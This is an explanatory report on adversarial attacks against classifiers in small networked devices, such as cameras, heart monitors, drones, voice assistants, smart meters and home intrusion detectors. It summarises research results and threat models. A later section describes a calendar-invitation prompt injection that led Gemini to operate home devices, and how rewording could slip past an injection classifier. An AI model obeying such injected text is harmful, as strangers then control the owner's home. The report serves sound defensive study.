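The easiest attack often involves no machine learning. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it down or put a bag over it, which works from every angle and against every model. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines would gain little from a number plate that only software misreads, because a person may review the photograph, whereas mud would hide the number from both.

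An attacker may only need to submit ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Cinotti's heart monitor misclassified 2% of its test sequences. At 78 seconds per sequence, it would make an error about every 65 minutes if errors were as common in use as in the test and spread evenly among patients.

A defence against small changes may fail against large ones. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes. They altered only the background, with no limit on the size of the changes, and reduced the network's accuracy to zero, although people could still read the digits. Even drawing a line across each image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model, caused an error after a median of six queries.

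Subtlety can still help an attacker avoid blame or keep an attack working longer before anyone notices. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper and had introduced the fast gradient sign method, partly disagreed with his colleagues. He thought the number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them, and use them on several models. Errors caused by small changes often meet all three conditions.

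Goodfellow also suggested choosing a model according to how often attackers are likely to be present. If a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs but raises it under attack, it reduces the total number of errors when:

share of inputs from attackers > loss / (loss + gain)

In one example in the paper, a defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A defence that lowered ordinary accuracy by 2 percentage points and raised accuracy under attack by 26 would have the same break-even point, because 2/28 is 7.1%. Few doorbells are likely to face attackers that often. If one input in 10,000 came from an attacker, this defence would be worthwhile only if an error under attack did about 770 times as much harm as an ordinary one. A military drone could easily face attackers more than 7.1% of the time, since many of the vehicles it looks for belong to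 people with a strong reason to hide them.

### A doorbell, a heart monitor and a drone

The threat models below are illustrations based on the experiments described so far. Each covers one plausible attacker, and other attackers would have different goals and budgets.

| | Doorbell camera | Wearable heart monitor | Drone's target finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A burglar | The wearer, who could lose a pilot's licence | The army whose trucks the drone hunts |
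| Access | The scene in front of the camera, and an identical camera at home | The electrodes and the whole device | The trucks and their surroundings, and any drones that crash |
| Knowledge | The brand, and whatever tests at home reveal | The device's answers, and perhaps the model | Little at first, possibly everything after a capture |
| Wanted error | A false reject, so that no alert goes out | A false reject, so that no doctor sees the rhythm | False rejects for trucks and false accepts for decoys |
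| Cost | A second camera and days of testing for one burglary | Hours or days of testing on a spare monitor | Laboratory staff and paint, with the laboratory work shared among many trucks |
| Simpler method | Cover the camera or use another door | Put the monitor on somebody else | Hide the truck under a net or in a barn |

A burglar trying to fool a doorbell camera has little reason to make an invisible change, because nobody may be watching the video live. But a passer-by might notice a strange costume, so the attack still has to look ordinary from the street. It is harder to make a patch that works throughout the approach, as it is when hiding a stop sign from a car. To have an even chance of evading 20 independent checks, the burglar would need a patch that works 96.6% of the time. The clothing patches described earlier worked best at close range, but a visitor usually comes into view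 from further away.

A burglar might instead trigger false alarms for several nights, until the owner turns off the alerts. That requires no knowledge of the model, only something that reliably sets off the camera. Either way, days of preparation may gain the burglar little when a hood already hides their face and a back door may have no camera.

The wearer of a heart monitor can attach anything to its electrodes and repeat a test as often as necessary. A stranger who wants to harm the wearer is a more frightening attacker but has much worse access. The radio attack on an electrocardiograph, for example, used an antenna within 5 centimetres of the leads.

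However, each answer takes 78 seconds, so 100 queries would take just over two hours, and the 2,000 needed for a substitute model like the one described earlier would take about 43 hours. These query counts come from attacks on image classifiers, so they are only a rough guide. The wearer would also need to change the timing of the detected beats, because the model receives no other input.

Faking an abnormal rhythm is harder than hiding one. Someone who wanted a false diagnosis, perhaps to support an insurance claim, would have to fool both the classifier and the doctor who receives the signal. A pilot who wants to hide an abnormal rhythm has to fool only the classifier, because the monitor sends a signal only when it detects an abnormality. The simplest trick is to put the monitor on a healthy friend, whose heartbeat the classifier would correctly label as normal.

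**The drone's target finder.** An army can justify attacks that would take a burglar too long, because it can use the result many times. Suppose a captured drone runs its model on a Jetson Nano, and extracting the model takes 12 days, the longer estimate in *BarraCUDA*. If the army uses the extracted model to design paint for 1,000 trucks, the extraction takes about 17 minutes per truck. A burglar who spent the same 12 days on one house would need that house alone to justify the time.

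The army's advantage is smaller if the drone's makers update its model often. With weekly updates, a model that takes 12 days to extract would be out of date before the extraction finished, although a pattern designed against it might still work against the new version. The paint also has to work from many heights and angles, and on trucks covered in mud or snow.

An army can also combine attacks. In the drone exercise that Bastian describes, the red team can use electronic interference to cut off human control and manipulate what the sensors receive. Without an operator to check the video, a decoy has to fool only the classifier. Even with an operator watching, the army may benefit when the classifier mistakes a decoy for a target, since a cheap decoy that draws one strike can save a real truck.

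## Why classifiers on small networked devices are fragile

Anyone who buys or captures a small networked device gets a copy of its model, and the same model may run in thousands of other devices. Makers also tend to shrink their models to fit cheap chips, update the devices rarely and link them to other machines. Some of these habits matter much more than others.

### Copying the model

An attacker can sometimes copy a model just by reading a file. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 machine-learning files from Apple's operating systems and found readable weights in 368 of them. Many of the files came from firmware that anyone can download, so an attacker would not need an iPhone. One download contained Siri's wake-word model, a five-layer network with 163 outputs. The evidence that this model's weights are readable is weaker, because in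 13 of the wake-word weight files every sampled value was the same.

Phone apps are similarly exposed. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a survey in which 41% of apps that use machine learning left their models unprotected, and models could still be extracted from 66% of the protected apps. In total, about 80% of the apps had models that were unprotected or could be extracted despite protection.

If the maker has blocked direct access to the model, an attacker can try to work out the weights from the chip's power use, as researchers did with the small ARM processor described earlier. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) found this much harder for a large network. With noise-free measurements, their simulated attacker needed fewer than ten recordings to recover an encryption key, but 5,000 to copy an eight-layer image classifier well enough to match its accuracy and 20,000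 to do the same for an 11-layer one. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million.

Rounding is one reason a network's weights are hard to recover from a chip's power readings. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts how it would change a running total inside the chip, and compares the prediction with the readings. A common 16-bit format has no number between 8 and 8.0078, so adding 0.002 or 0.003 to a total of 8 leaves it at 8, and the attacker cannot tell which was added. Earlier attacks on graphics processors recovered only a small number of weights, so the 12 days assumed for the captured drone may be far too short for a large network.

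An attacker who only wants to fool the model needs only a rough copy of it. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) used 50,000 images and the target's outputs to train a substitute for a microcontroller's image classifier. In their scenario, the attacker bypasses the camera, feeds images straight into the chip and reads the results from an output pin, which would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the chip.

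The substitute model classified about five in six images the same way as the original. Image changes of about 3% of the brightness range, designed using the substitute, cut the original's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. The accuracy of a person detector, which is closer to what a doorbell would use, fell only from 86.1% to 73.4%. The researchers also queried each model with images from its own training collection, which a real attacker might not have.

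### Using one copy against many devices

If two devices run identical models, an input that fools one will fool the other. Agyemang and colleagues tested Apple's text-message filter for Indian English by inserting invisible characters into 20 messages, and the filter changed its answer on 13 of them. Copies of the filter from an iPhone, an iPad and a test device all gave identical outputs.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, tested whether attacks built on one model also work on slightly different versions of it. They altered the structure and weights of an image classifier to give each simulated device its own version. Attacks built on the original model succeeded 80.0% of the time against the altered versions, while attacks built on one altered version succeeded 45.5% of the time against the others. It would therefore be much worse for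 the maker if an attacker obtained the original model than if the attacker obtained the version on a single device.

The same study reports that adversarial training stopped none of the attacks between devices. That is hard to reconcile with *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026), in which an adversarially trained network still read 91% of attacked digits correctly when the attacker knew every weight. The two studies used different networks and attacks, so the 0% figure probably doesn't hold for every adversarially trained model. But even if a model resists most attacks, an attacker can search in private for the ones that work and use them elsewhere.

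Every model in these tests received the same digital image. But doorbell cameras on different streets never capture quite the same image, so a patch that works at one door may fail at another.

### Fewer bits and fewer connections

Engineers shrink models in two main ways. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits, usually 8 instead of 32, which leaves 256 possible values. Pruning removes connections, usually those with the smallest weights.

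*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that quantisation makes models more fragile because each layer adds a rounding error, which can amplify an attacker's small change. According to the paper, a hardware fault that flips one bit also matters more in a number stored in fewer bits. However, its example of a harmless flip in a 32-bit number involves one of the bits that hold the fine detail. Flipping one of the bits that set the scale can change a 32-bit number enormously.

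In recent measurements, moderately shrinking classifiers had little effect. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, attacked classifiers that use brain signals to tell which of four movements a person is imagining. The table shows the results for one of the two designs they tested.

| Version of the model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, all connections | 57.4% | 22.8% |
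| 8-bit | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| Half the connections removed | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| 70% of the connections removed | 26.0% | 24.0% |

The last version was already close to the 25% accuracy expected from guessing, which is the only reason it seems to lose almost nothing under attack. When the researchers ran 8-bit models on a Jetson board, 95 to 98% of the answers matched those in the simulation.

Pruning did make attacks transfer slightly less well. Rehman and Shafique measured this as:

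transfer efficiency = (ordinary accuracy − accuracy under transferred attack) / (ordinary accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

A value of 1 means that an attack built on another version of the model works as well as one built on the target. Between the full and half-pruned models, the value was 0.963 in one direction and 0.928 in the other, a difference of roughly one to two and a half percentage points of accuracy. Between the full and 8-bit models, it was above 0.99, so an attacker could design an attack on the full model and use it against the 8-bit one with almost no loss of effectiveness.

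Dangarikar and Merkel also found that pruning had little effect. With up to 80% of the connections removed, their digit classifier's accuracy under attack stayed between 89.6% and 92.3%. Among the earlier studies they cite, one found that heavy pruning made a network easier to attack, and two found that it made networks more robust. The studies differ in which connections they removed and how they trained the networks, and classifying digits is an easy task.

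Some tests suggest that 8-bit models are much safer. Huckelberry and colleagues compare their attack with an earlier team's results on the same kind of image classifier.

| Attack | 32-bit accuracy, before and after | 8-bit accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO, which estimates gradients from scores | 88.3% to 24.7% | 87.5% to 87.5% |
| Square Attack, with small changes | 88.3% to 6.1% | 87.5% to 82.3% |
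| Boundary Attack, which uses only decisions | 88.3% to 7.7% | 87.5% to 6.5% |
| Attack through a substitute | 84.8% to 40.2% | 85.3% to 38.0% |

ZOO and the Square Attack make small changes to an input and measure how the model's scores change. In an 8-bit model, rounding can erase the effect of a small change, so the attacker learns nothing from it. A full-precision substitute model doesn't round as coarsely, and its gradients still help the attacker. Most of the 8-bit model's apparent safety therefore comes from the choice of attack. Some of it may be real, since the Boundary Attack needed changes about eight times as large on the 8-bit model.

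Huckelberry and colleagues report that their attack did almost as much damage to the 32-bit model as to the quantised one. This suggests that the attack is not specific to quantised hardware, although they describe it that way.

Very small models may have a different weakness in that each weight matters more. Agyemang and colleagues overwrote four weights in a 208-byte file on a test device, which made a model that helps choose Apple's suggestions reverse its answer on seven of eight inputs. They had to break the device's security first, but then found nothing that checked whether the weights were genuine.

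### Splitting a model between a device and a server

An Echo sends audio to a server, but some devices run the first layers of a neural network and send the resulting numbers to a server, which runs the rest. Splitting the neural network this way saves power on the device, but anyone who controls the connection can change the numbers before they reach the server.

Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, describe an attacker who records this traffic and uses it to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and rebuilds it. The attacker then blends the compressed form of a genuine message with one that leads to a different answer:

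blend = (1 − v) × genuine + v × target

The strength v runs from 0 to 1. The attacker rebuilds a full-size message from the blend and sends it to the server. With one image classifier split after its third layer, a strength of 0.6 produced wrong answers 98.7% of the time. A strength of 0, which adds nothing from the target, still produced wrong answers 83.3% of the time. Most of the errors in this test therefore came from the imperfect rebuilding, so the attack would be less useful to someone who wanted a particular wrong answer.

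The server can use an autoencoder of its own, trained on genuine messages, to detect tampering. It flags any message that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly or that has an unusual compressed form. On a clean connection, this detector caught 94.5% of the altered messages and falsely flagged 0.4% of the genuine ones. On a noisy connection, it caught 95.8% but falsely flagged 30.1%. For a camera that sends one image a second, the noise would raise false alarms from about 14 an hour to more than 1,000.

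Noise at a level the researchers call severe lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points. Noise affects the detector more because it adds up squared errors, so one large error can dominate the total. If 1,000 numbers are each off by 0.1, the total is 10. A burst of interference that shifts a single number by 5 adds another 25. An operator who raises the alarm threshold to allow for such bursts also lets an attacker make larger changes without triggering the alarm.

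Yousefi and Debroy improved the detector by adding measures based on the median, which a few extreme values hardly affect. In one test with moderate noise and a strong attack, accuracy rose from 48.9% to 85.2%. With extreme noise, accuracy was only 55.7%, little better than chance.

The noise in these experiments was simulated. Many digital connections detect corrupted data and resend it, so the problem is most serious where a system accepts errors to save time, or where the noise arises inside the device. Cryptographic authentication would reveal changes made on the connection, no matter how noisy it was. But according to a survey summarised by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, TLS, the usual protection for internet traffic, is too demanding for microcontrollers.

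### Pooling the readings of many sensors

A hub can combine readings from many sensors so that one broken sensor does not decide the outcome. This gives less protection when an attacker controls several sensors. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (*Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT*, 2020) simulated 20 sensors reporting to a hub that chose between two answers. The attacker controlled eight sensors and could see the hub's decisions but did not know how it reached them.

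The attacker first trained a neural network to predict the hub's decision from the eight readings. The attacker then falsified those readings only when the prediction was uncertain, because the honest sensors were then likely to disagree with each other. These attacks reversed the hub's decision 83% of the time with a confidence threshold of 0.7, and 72% of the time with a threshold of 0.75.

A simple majority vote shows why eight false votes can be enough, although the simulated hub used a more complicated rule. If nine of the 12 honest sensors vote for the right answer, the other three and the eight false votes outnumber them 11 to 9. The attacker fails only if at least ten honest sensors are right, and exactly ten would produce a tie, which might still cause trouble.

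The 83% figure covers only the rounds the attacker chose to attack. An attacker who acted in one round out of ten would corrupt about 8% of all decisions. That could ruin a system that needs steady accuracy, but it would be less useful to a burglar who needs an alarm to fail at a particular moment. The readings were also random numbers drawn from bell curves, so the simulation is weak evidence of how often real sensors would be divided.

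### Old models and unchecked answers

A copied model stays useful to an attacker for as long as devices keep running it. Agyemang and colleagues found six text-filter files on an iPhone X with iOS 16.7, and four of them were identical to files on a test device with iOS 26.1, three major versions later. Apple may have had no reason to change them, but an attack designed using those four files would still work on the newer system.

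Apple can send updates to most of its customers, but Huckelberry and colleagues say that updating the firmware of many embedded devices is difficult or impossible. Even when a fix exists, it may spread slowly. If 10% of the remaining vulnerable devices installed it each month, 28% would still be vulnerable after a year.

A long service life also gives conditions more time to drift from those in the training data. A tree may grow in front of a camera, or a patient may receive a pacemaker that changes the shape of each heartbeat. Hardware can wear out too. Dangarikar and Merkel simulated failing memory by setting random weights to zero. Once more than about 20% of the weights had failed, an adversarially trained network lost accuracy faster than an ordinary one. This suggests that training a model to resist attacks can make it less tolerant of faults, although results varied widely between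 runs and a device that had lost so many weights would probably have other problems.

Often nobody checks a classifier's output. Petrov could overrule the Soviet satellites' warning, but Cinotti's heart monitor discards any signal it classifies as normal before a doctor sees it. A second classifier is not always an adequate substitute for a person. Apple's text filter uses one model to separate promotions from other messages and another to sort those other messages into types. Both models take the same text as input, and the invisible characters changed the output of at least one of them on 18 of the 20 test messages.

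### The Verkada breach

Attackers may not need to capture a device if its maker's systems are badly protected. In March 2021, a hacker who breached the camera maker Verkada could access 150,000 cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. According to the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, the hacker could also access audio recordings and customers' addresses and Wi-Fi credentials.

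The security company Duo reports that the hacker got into a support account with administrative privileges, then used a flaw in the customer-support server to gain wider control. According to The Record, the US government alleged that Verkada had left vulnerabilities unfixed after an outside consultant's assessment only weeks earlier. Verkada disputes the scale of the intrusion, and found no evidence that the hacker had accessed anything beyond some of the cameras of 97 customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage*.

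These accounts contain no report that the hacker copied or attacked a model. But someone with live video from a camera could learn its angle and lighting, which the designer of a physical patch needs to know. An intruder with administrative control might also be able to switch off alerts or replace software without needing to fool the classifier.

### Would the cloud be safer?

Verkada's cameras ran AI on their own hardware, but the hacker got in through the company's central systems, so the breach is poor evidence that edge devices are more fragile than cloud services. Tsiatsikas and colleagues point out that running the model locally sends less private data across the network and gives a remote attacker fewer ways in. A cloud classifier that anyone can query also lets attackers use its answers to build a substitute model, as researchers showed with classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

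| | Model on the device | Model in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the model | Buy or capture one device | Break into a server, or imitate the model through queries |
| Testing an attack | In private, but only with a device in hand | From anywhere, but the company can count and block queries |
| Data sent over the network | Little or none | Every recording or image |
| Fixing a flaw | Every device has to install the update | The company changes one system |

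The strongest reasons to consider classifiers on edge devices more vulnerable are that attackers can copy the model and test attacks in private, and that updates are slow. The case that these classifiers are easier to fool is weaker. A patch that fools a doorbell's model would probably fool the same model in a data centre, and a laser aimed at a microphone works wherever the speech recogniser runs. A data centre can run a larger model, but tests of quantisation and pruning give little reason to think that size alone would protect it.

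A fair test would attack the same product with its model on the device and then with it in the cloud, but none of these studies did so. Many products also use both the device and the cloud. An Echo, for example, runs a wake-word model that an attacker can study by buying another Echo, and it sends recordings to servers that an attacker might break into.

Whether a classifier should run on the device or on a distant server depends on the likely attacker. A family worried about hackers abroad is safer with a camera that keeps its video at home, provided the maker cannot access the camera remotely. An army whose drones crash behind enemy lines has to assume that the enemy will study any model on board. Moving the model to a distant server would prevent the enemy from recovering it from a crashed drone, but the enemy could then cut the drone off from the model by jamming its radio link.

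## Attacks on classifiers in the home

Researchers have attacked classifiers in voice assistants, cameras, electricity meters and the software that protects home networks. Many of these attacks had high success rates, but the attacker often started with access that a stranger would struggle to get. The most dependable attacks on voice assistants did not fool the speech recogniser.

### Commands hidden in noise

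Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, tried to disguise voice commands as noise, so that an attacker could tell a phone to open a website without alerting its owner. They converted a spoken command into the few features that speech recognisers use, then turned those features back into sound, which removed much of what people listen for. They played the result to a phone and adjusted four settings, looking for a version that the phone would recognise and a person would not. They did not need any knowledge of the phone's speech-recognition model.

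To test the commands, the researchers placed a loudspeaker about 3 metres from a Samsung phone and an iPhone, both running Google's speech recogniser, and played background noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall. Paid online workers transcribed the same commands.

| Command | Phones, normal version | Phones, disguised | People, normal version | People, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
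| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Only "OK Google" was a clear success. The team had thought the disguised "Call 911" was unintelligible, but the workers understood it better than the normal version, perhaps because Americans know the phrase well. The workers could replay each recording, so an owner caught by surprise might understand less. The phones recognised nothing from more than 3.5 metres away.

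The team did much better against CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose workings they knew completely. A recogniser cuts its input into short frames, and a speech sound normally lasts about a dozen of them. The researchers aimed for four frames per sound. Sphinx still recognised one such command in 82 of 100 attempts, while people grasped the meaning in only 1 of 377 transcriptions.

Producing that command took 32 hours, because the computer had to play each candidate through a loudspeaker and correct for the distortion. The microphone was half a metre away in a quiet room. Carlini and colleagues did not test a smart speaker, and in 2016 they knew of no device with a defence against hidden commands. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) point out in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* that hidden commands often depended on a particular model,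 microphone and loudspeaker, and they present an attack meant to avoid those limits.

### Music that blocks the wake word

Li, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Music*, tried to cause false rejects instead, by playing music that stops an Amazon Echo from detecting "Alexa". They attacked the wake-word detector because Amazon updates it much less often than the speech recognisers on its servers. They could not inspect the detector's internals, so they built a substitute from Amazon's published descriptions of its design.

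The sound had to pass for music, so the team simulated a plucked guitar string:

y(n) = c × [y(n−D) + y(n−D−1)] / 2

Here y(n) is the n-th sound sample, and D is roughly the number of samples in one cycle of the note, so a smaller D gives a higher pitch. The simulation starts with a burst of random values, and repeated averaging smooths them into a note. The factor c, slightly below 1, makes the note fade. The team could calculate how each note's pitch and volume affected the substitute's loss, so they used projected gradient descent to compose the music. They also averaged over simulated room echoes, and without that step the music had no effect.

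In the main test, the music cut a real Echo's detection rate for genuine wake words from 92% to 10%. The paper's headline figure, the F1 score, fell from 92.5% to 11.0%, but it is harder to interpret because it combines false accepts and false rejects. The paper describes false accepts as relatively uncommon, yet it also reports that only 11% of the Echo's detections under attack were genuine, which implies about eight false accepts for every correct detection.

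The team also varied the volume and the distance. Each row below combines 90 attempts by two people, who stood between 1.3 and 3.1 metres from the Echo.

| Sound | Distance from the Echo | Volume | Times the Echo responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guitar music | 2.3 m | 70 decibels | 89 of 90 |
| Adversarial music | 2.3 m | 70 decibels | 14 of 90 |
| Adversarial music | 2.3 m | 40 decibels | 39 of 90 |
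| Adversarial music | 1.4 m | 70 decibels | 0 of 90 |

The people speaking averaged 70 decibels, so the music worked without drowning them out. But it had to be playing already when somebody said "Alexa". When it started a second later, the Echo responded every time. An attacker would therefore have to leave the music running near the Echo, and the owner could turn it off. The paper reports no fix from Amazon.

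### A speaker that gives itself orders

Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022), in *Alexa versus Alexa*, made an Echo Dot obey commands played through its own loudspeaker. An attacker could stream the commands from a phone paired over Bluetooth, or trick the owner into opening an Alexa app (a "skill") that played them as a radio station. The team also tried hidden commands, but these rarely worked, so they used ordinary synthetic speech.

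An Echo lowers its playback volume when it hears its wake word, which made the rest of a long command played through the speaker too quiet to recognise. This prevented the team from dialling a full phone number until they found that playing "Echo, turn off" over Bluetooth stopped the Echo from lowering its volume for the rest of the stream. Using this bug, they turned off the lights in 93% of attempts, called the right number in 73% and changed a linked calendar in 88%. They also bought something from Amazon on every attempt, but there were apparently only five attempts, and one order was for the wrong product.

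The researchers then tested the attack in three volunteers' homes, using their own Echo. Pairing a phone took about 25 seconds, and nobody noticed. The researchers could then reconnect and issue commands from outside each home, through one or two walls and from 3 to 8 metres away. Everyone in the same room as the speaker heard the commands, but nobody in a non-adjacent room did.

The attack could also open a skill that impersonated Alexa. Amazon's rules limited a skill's silences to ten seconds, but the researchers kept the skill open for over an hour by chaining together more than 400 ten-second pauses. In the three homes, the skill intercepted all 41 of the volunteers' commands. All the volunteers noticed slow or wrong answers, but only one thought it safer to restart the device, while the others blamed a bug.

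Amazon rated the flaws as medium severity, but *CVE-2022-25809* (2022), the vulnerability record published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the attack 9.8 out of 10 (critical). In March 2022, Amazon told Threatpost that it had fixed the problem with long silences and that it monitors skills for malicious behaviour. Its statement did not mention commands sent over Bluetooth. John Bambenek of the security company Netenrich told Threatpost that people in domestic violence situations were most at risk. An abusive partner could easily get 25 seconds alone with the speaker.

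As with Burger King's advert and the ultrasonic and laser commands, the recogniser transcribed the words correctly, so no classifier made a mistake. But it could not identify who had given the order.

### When the assistant is a language model

Older voice assistants match a request to a limited set of actions. Assistants built on large language models, which generate text and can choose which software tools to use, also read emails, calendars and web pages for their owners. An attacker can therefore send a written command without needing a loudspeaker near the device.

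In August 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini operate devices in a home. The invitation's title contained instructions to wait until the owner typed something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then operate the devices. Gemini read the title with the rest of the calendar when the owner asked about the week's events. In a Tel Aviv apartment, the researchers used such invitations to turn off the lights, raise the shutters and switch on a boiler. They had warned Google that February, and Google added defences before the public demonstration, including asking the owner to confirm some actions.

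This attack is an injected instruction, not a misclassification. Gemini read the invitation accurately but treated a stranger's text as an order from its owner. Limiting what the assistant may do after reading outside text would help prevent this, but more accurate reading would not. Misclassification can still play a part if the maker adds a classifier to detect injected instructions. An attacker who rewords the invitation until that classifier labels it harmless has carried out an evasion attack, and the assistant then follows the injected instruction.

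### Patterned clothing and a wrapped car

Someone who wants to avoid a home camera's alerts needs a pattern that works while they move. This is difficult with clothing because fabric wrinkles as the wearer moves. In 2019, Kaidi Xu and colleagues simulated wrinkles when they optimised a T-shirt pattern. The printed shirt hid its wearer from the YOLOv2 object detector in 57% of video frames, compared with 18% for an earlier method.

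A shirt that hides its wearer in 57% of frames would rarely get past a camera that sends an alert after a single detection. If frames were independent, it would hide its wearer through five frames in a row only 6% of the time. Successive frames are similar, so the real chance is probably higher.

In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the video channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose licence-plate readers are used in many American neighbourhoods. Swearingen presented the test at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. He said the test "proved it was effective", according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

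Swearingen's software paints a pattern on an object, checks whether a detector still recognises the object, and adjusts the pattern if it does. He said he had run about 31 million tests in a year and had produced patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried. He said some of those detectors are part of systems associated with Flock.

The results on open-source detectors make some transfer to Flock's camera plausible, but they do not show how often. TechSpot quotes Swearingen's verdict on the drive but gives no number of passes or detection rate. A convincing test would compare the camera's logs for the same car with and without the wrap, over many passes and in different light. It would also record whether the software read the number plate. If the plate reader works separately from the vehicle detector, it could still identify a car that the detector missed because of the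 wrap. People watching the video would easily recognise a car in such an unusual pattern.

### Appliance readings from a smart meter

A smart meter records how much electricity a home uses, and a classifier can estimate from the total which appliances are running. Utilities can use the results to forecast demand or set prices. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack for Deep Learning Classifiers in IoT Applications*, Singh and Sikdar attacked five such classifiers, each of which detects whether one type of appliance is on. They used readings taken every six seconds in British homes.

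The attacker trains a substitute model and changes the readings in small steps:

x(t+1) = x(t) + a × g(t) / |g(t)|

The readings after t steps are x(t), and g(t) is the gradient of the substitute's score for the wrong answer. Dividing by the gradient's length, |g(t)|, gives every step the same total size, a. In one version, the attacker stops when the substitute gives the wrong answer and never queries the real classifier. In the other, the attacker checks progress against the real classifier up to four times. The table shows how often the real classifier changed its answer.

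| Appliance | No queries | Up to four queries |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 47.5% | 76.7% |
| Vacuum cleaner | 21.8% | 57.9% |
| Microwave | 35.5% | 54.7% |
| Hair dryer | 52.5% | 82.1% |
| Toaster | 37.3% | 69.7% |

The attack is black-box, but the attacker has two large advantages. The substitute model learned from a separate fifth of the same dataset, so its training data closely resembled the target's. The attacker also starts with the ability to alter the meter's data, for example after breaking its encryption or taking over a router. Someone with that much control could lower a bill by reporting less electricity use, without fooling a classifier. The attack makes more sense for someone who wants to hide a household's habits or distort a utility's forecasts while leaving the total reported use almost unchanged.

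Singh and Sikdar conclude that methods for spotting unusual data could not detect the altered readings. They base this on two summary measures, the overall size and direction of each set of readings, which had similar distributions before and after the attack. A detector could check other things, such as whether a supposed kettle switches on and off as sharply as a real one. The published algorithm does not ensure that the altered readings are physically possible, or even above zero.

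### Network traffic that still has to work

Home devices send fairly regular traffic, so a classifier on the router can learn to recognise an intruder's traffic. An attacker trying to evade this classifier cannot change the traffic as freely as they could change the pixels in a picture. In *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification*, Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023) require the altered traffic to be valid, meaning that a network could carry it, and to still work as an attack.

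Suppose an attacker floods a camera with packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and the gaps between packets range from 1 to 5 milliseconds. A program that changes each number separately might raise the shortest gap to 8 milliseconds and leave the longest at 5. The classifier might then report harmless traffic, but no real traffic could have a shortest gap that exceeds its longest. If the attacker raises both gaps to two seconds, the traffic is valid but too slow to overwhelm the camera, so "harmless" would be the correct label.

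Vitorino and colleagues attacked four classifiers by altering malicious traffic recorded from infected home devices. All four had detected over 99% of the original malicious traffic, but the worst affected detected only 68.35% after the alterations. Classifiers trained with one altered copy of each malicious example did much better.

Anthi, Williams and colleagues studied a model smart home with cameras, a smart plug, an Echo Dot and other products in *Hardening machine learning denial of service (DoS) defences against adversarial attacks* (2021). They recorded normal traffic and floods meant to disable devices, and trained a decision tree, which classifies each packet by asking yes-or-no questions. They then changed the attack packets' length, several on-off settings and the "time to live", which limits how many routers a packet can pass through.

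| Test of the decision tree | Attack packets detected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original packets | 16,495 of 16,495 | over 99.9% |
| Only time to live changed | 6,901 of 16,495 | 70.9% |
| All chosen features except timing changed | 3,345 of 16,495 | 60.1% |

Changing only the time-to-live value hid more than half of the attack packets. The researchers' attack tool had set this value to 64 by default, so the tree had probably learned to recognise the tool's settings as much as the flood itself. Retraining the tree with some altered packets brought its F1 score back up from 52.7% to 99.5%, but the altered packets in the test data were made by the same rules as those in the training data, so different changes might still have worked. The team edited recorded data and did not send the altered packets to a device, so the experiment does not show that the altered flood would have disabled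 anything.

In *AdIoTack*, Pashamokhtari, Batista and Habibi Gharakheili (2022) tested their attack on a live network with nine consumer devices. An infected computer in the home sends requests to a device and forges the return address to be that of a victim outside the home, so the device floods the victim with replies. The classifier had learned each device's normal traffic and detected the ordinary version of this attack. The researchers, who had complete knowledge of the classifier, added a small number of decoy packets to make the device's traffic look normal.

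This worked because some paths through a decision tree have no upper limit. A rule that accepts "more than 100 packets a minute" for a television stick also accepts a million, provided the other features look right. In the live test, the classifier missed nearly every altered attack on three representative devices. On three others, including an Echo, the attack was impossible because the devices' traffic left no room for the decoys or their network connections interfered. Timing also mattered because the classifier classified traffic in one-minute windows. When the attack on a motion sensor started 30 seconds out of sync with these windows, its success rate fell to 23%.

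The team then added upper limits to the tree based on the highest traffic in its training data, such as four address lookups a minute for the Echo. The corrected classifier detected 92% of the altered attacks. Smaller attacks could still stay below the limits but would do less damage.

### What the law requires of makers

Since April 29, 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure regime has barred makers of most consumer devices sold in the UK from using one default password for every unit. They must also publish a way to report security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates, though the regime sets no minimum period. It excludes smart meters and medical devices, which come under other rules. It also sets no standard for how well a classifier must work, so a camera could comply even if a patterned shirt could fool its classifier.

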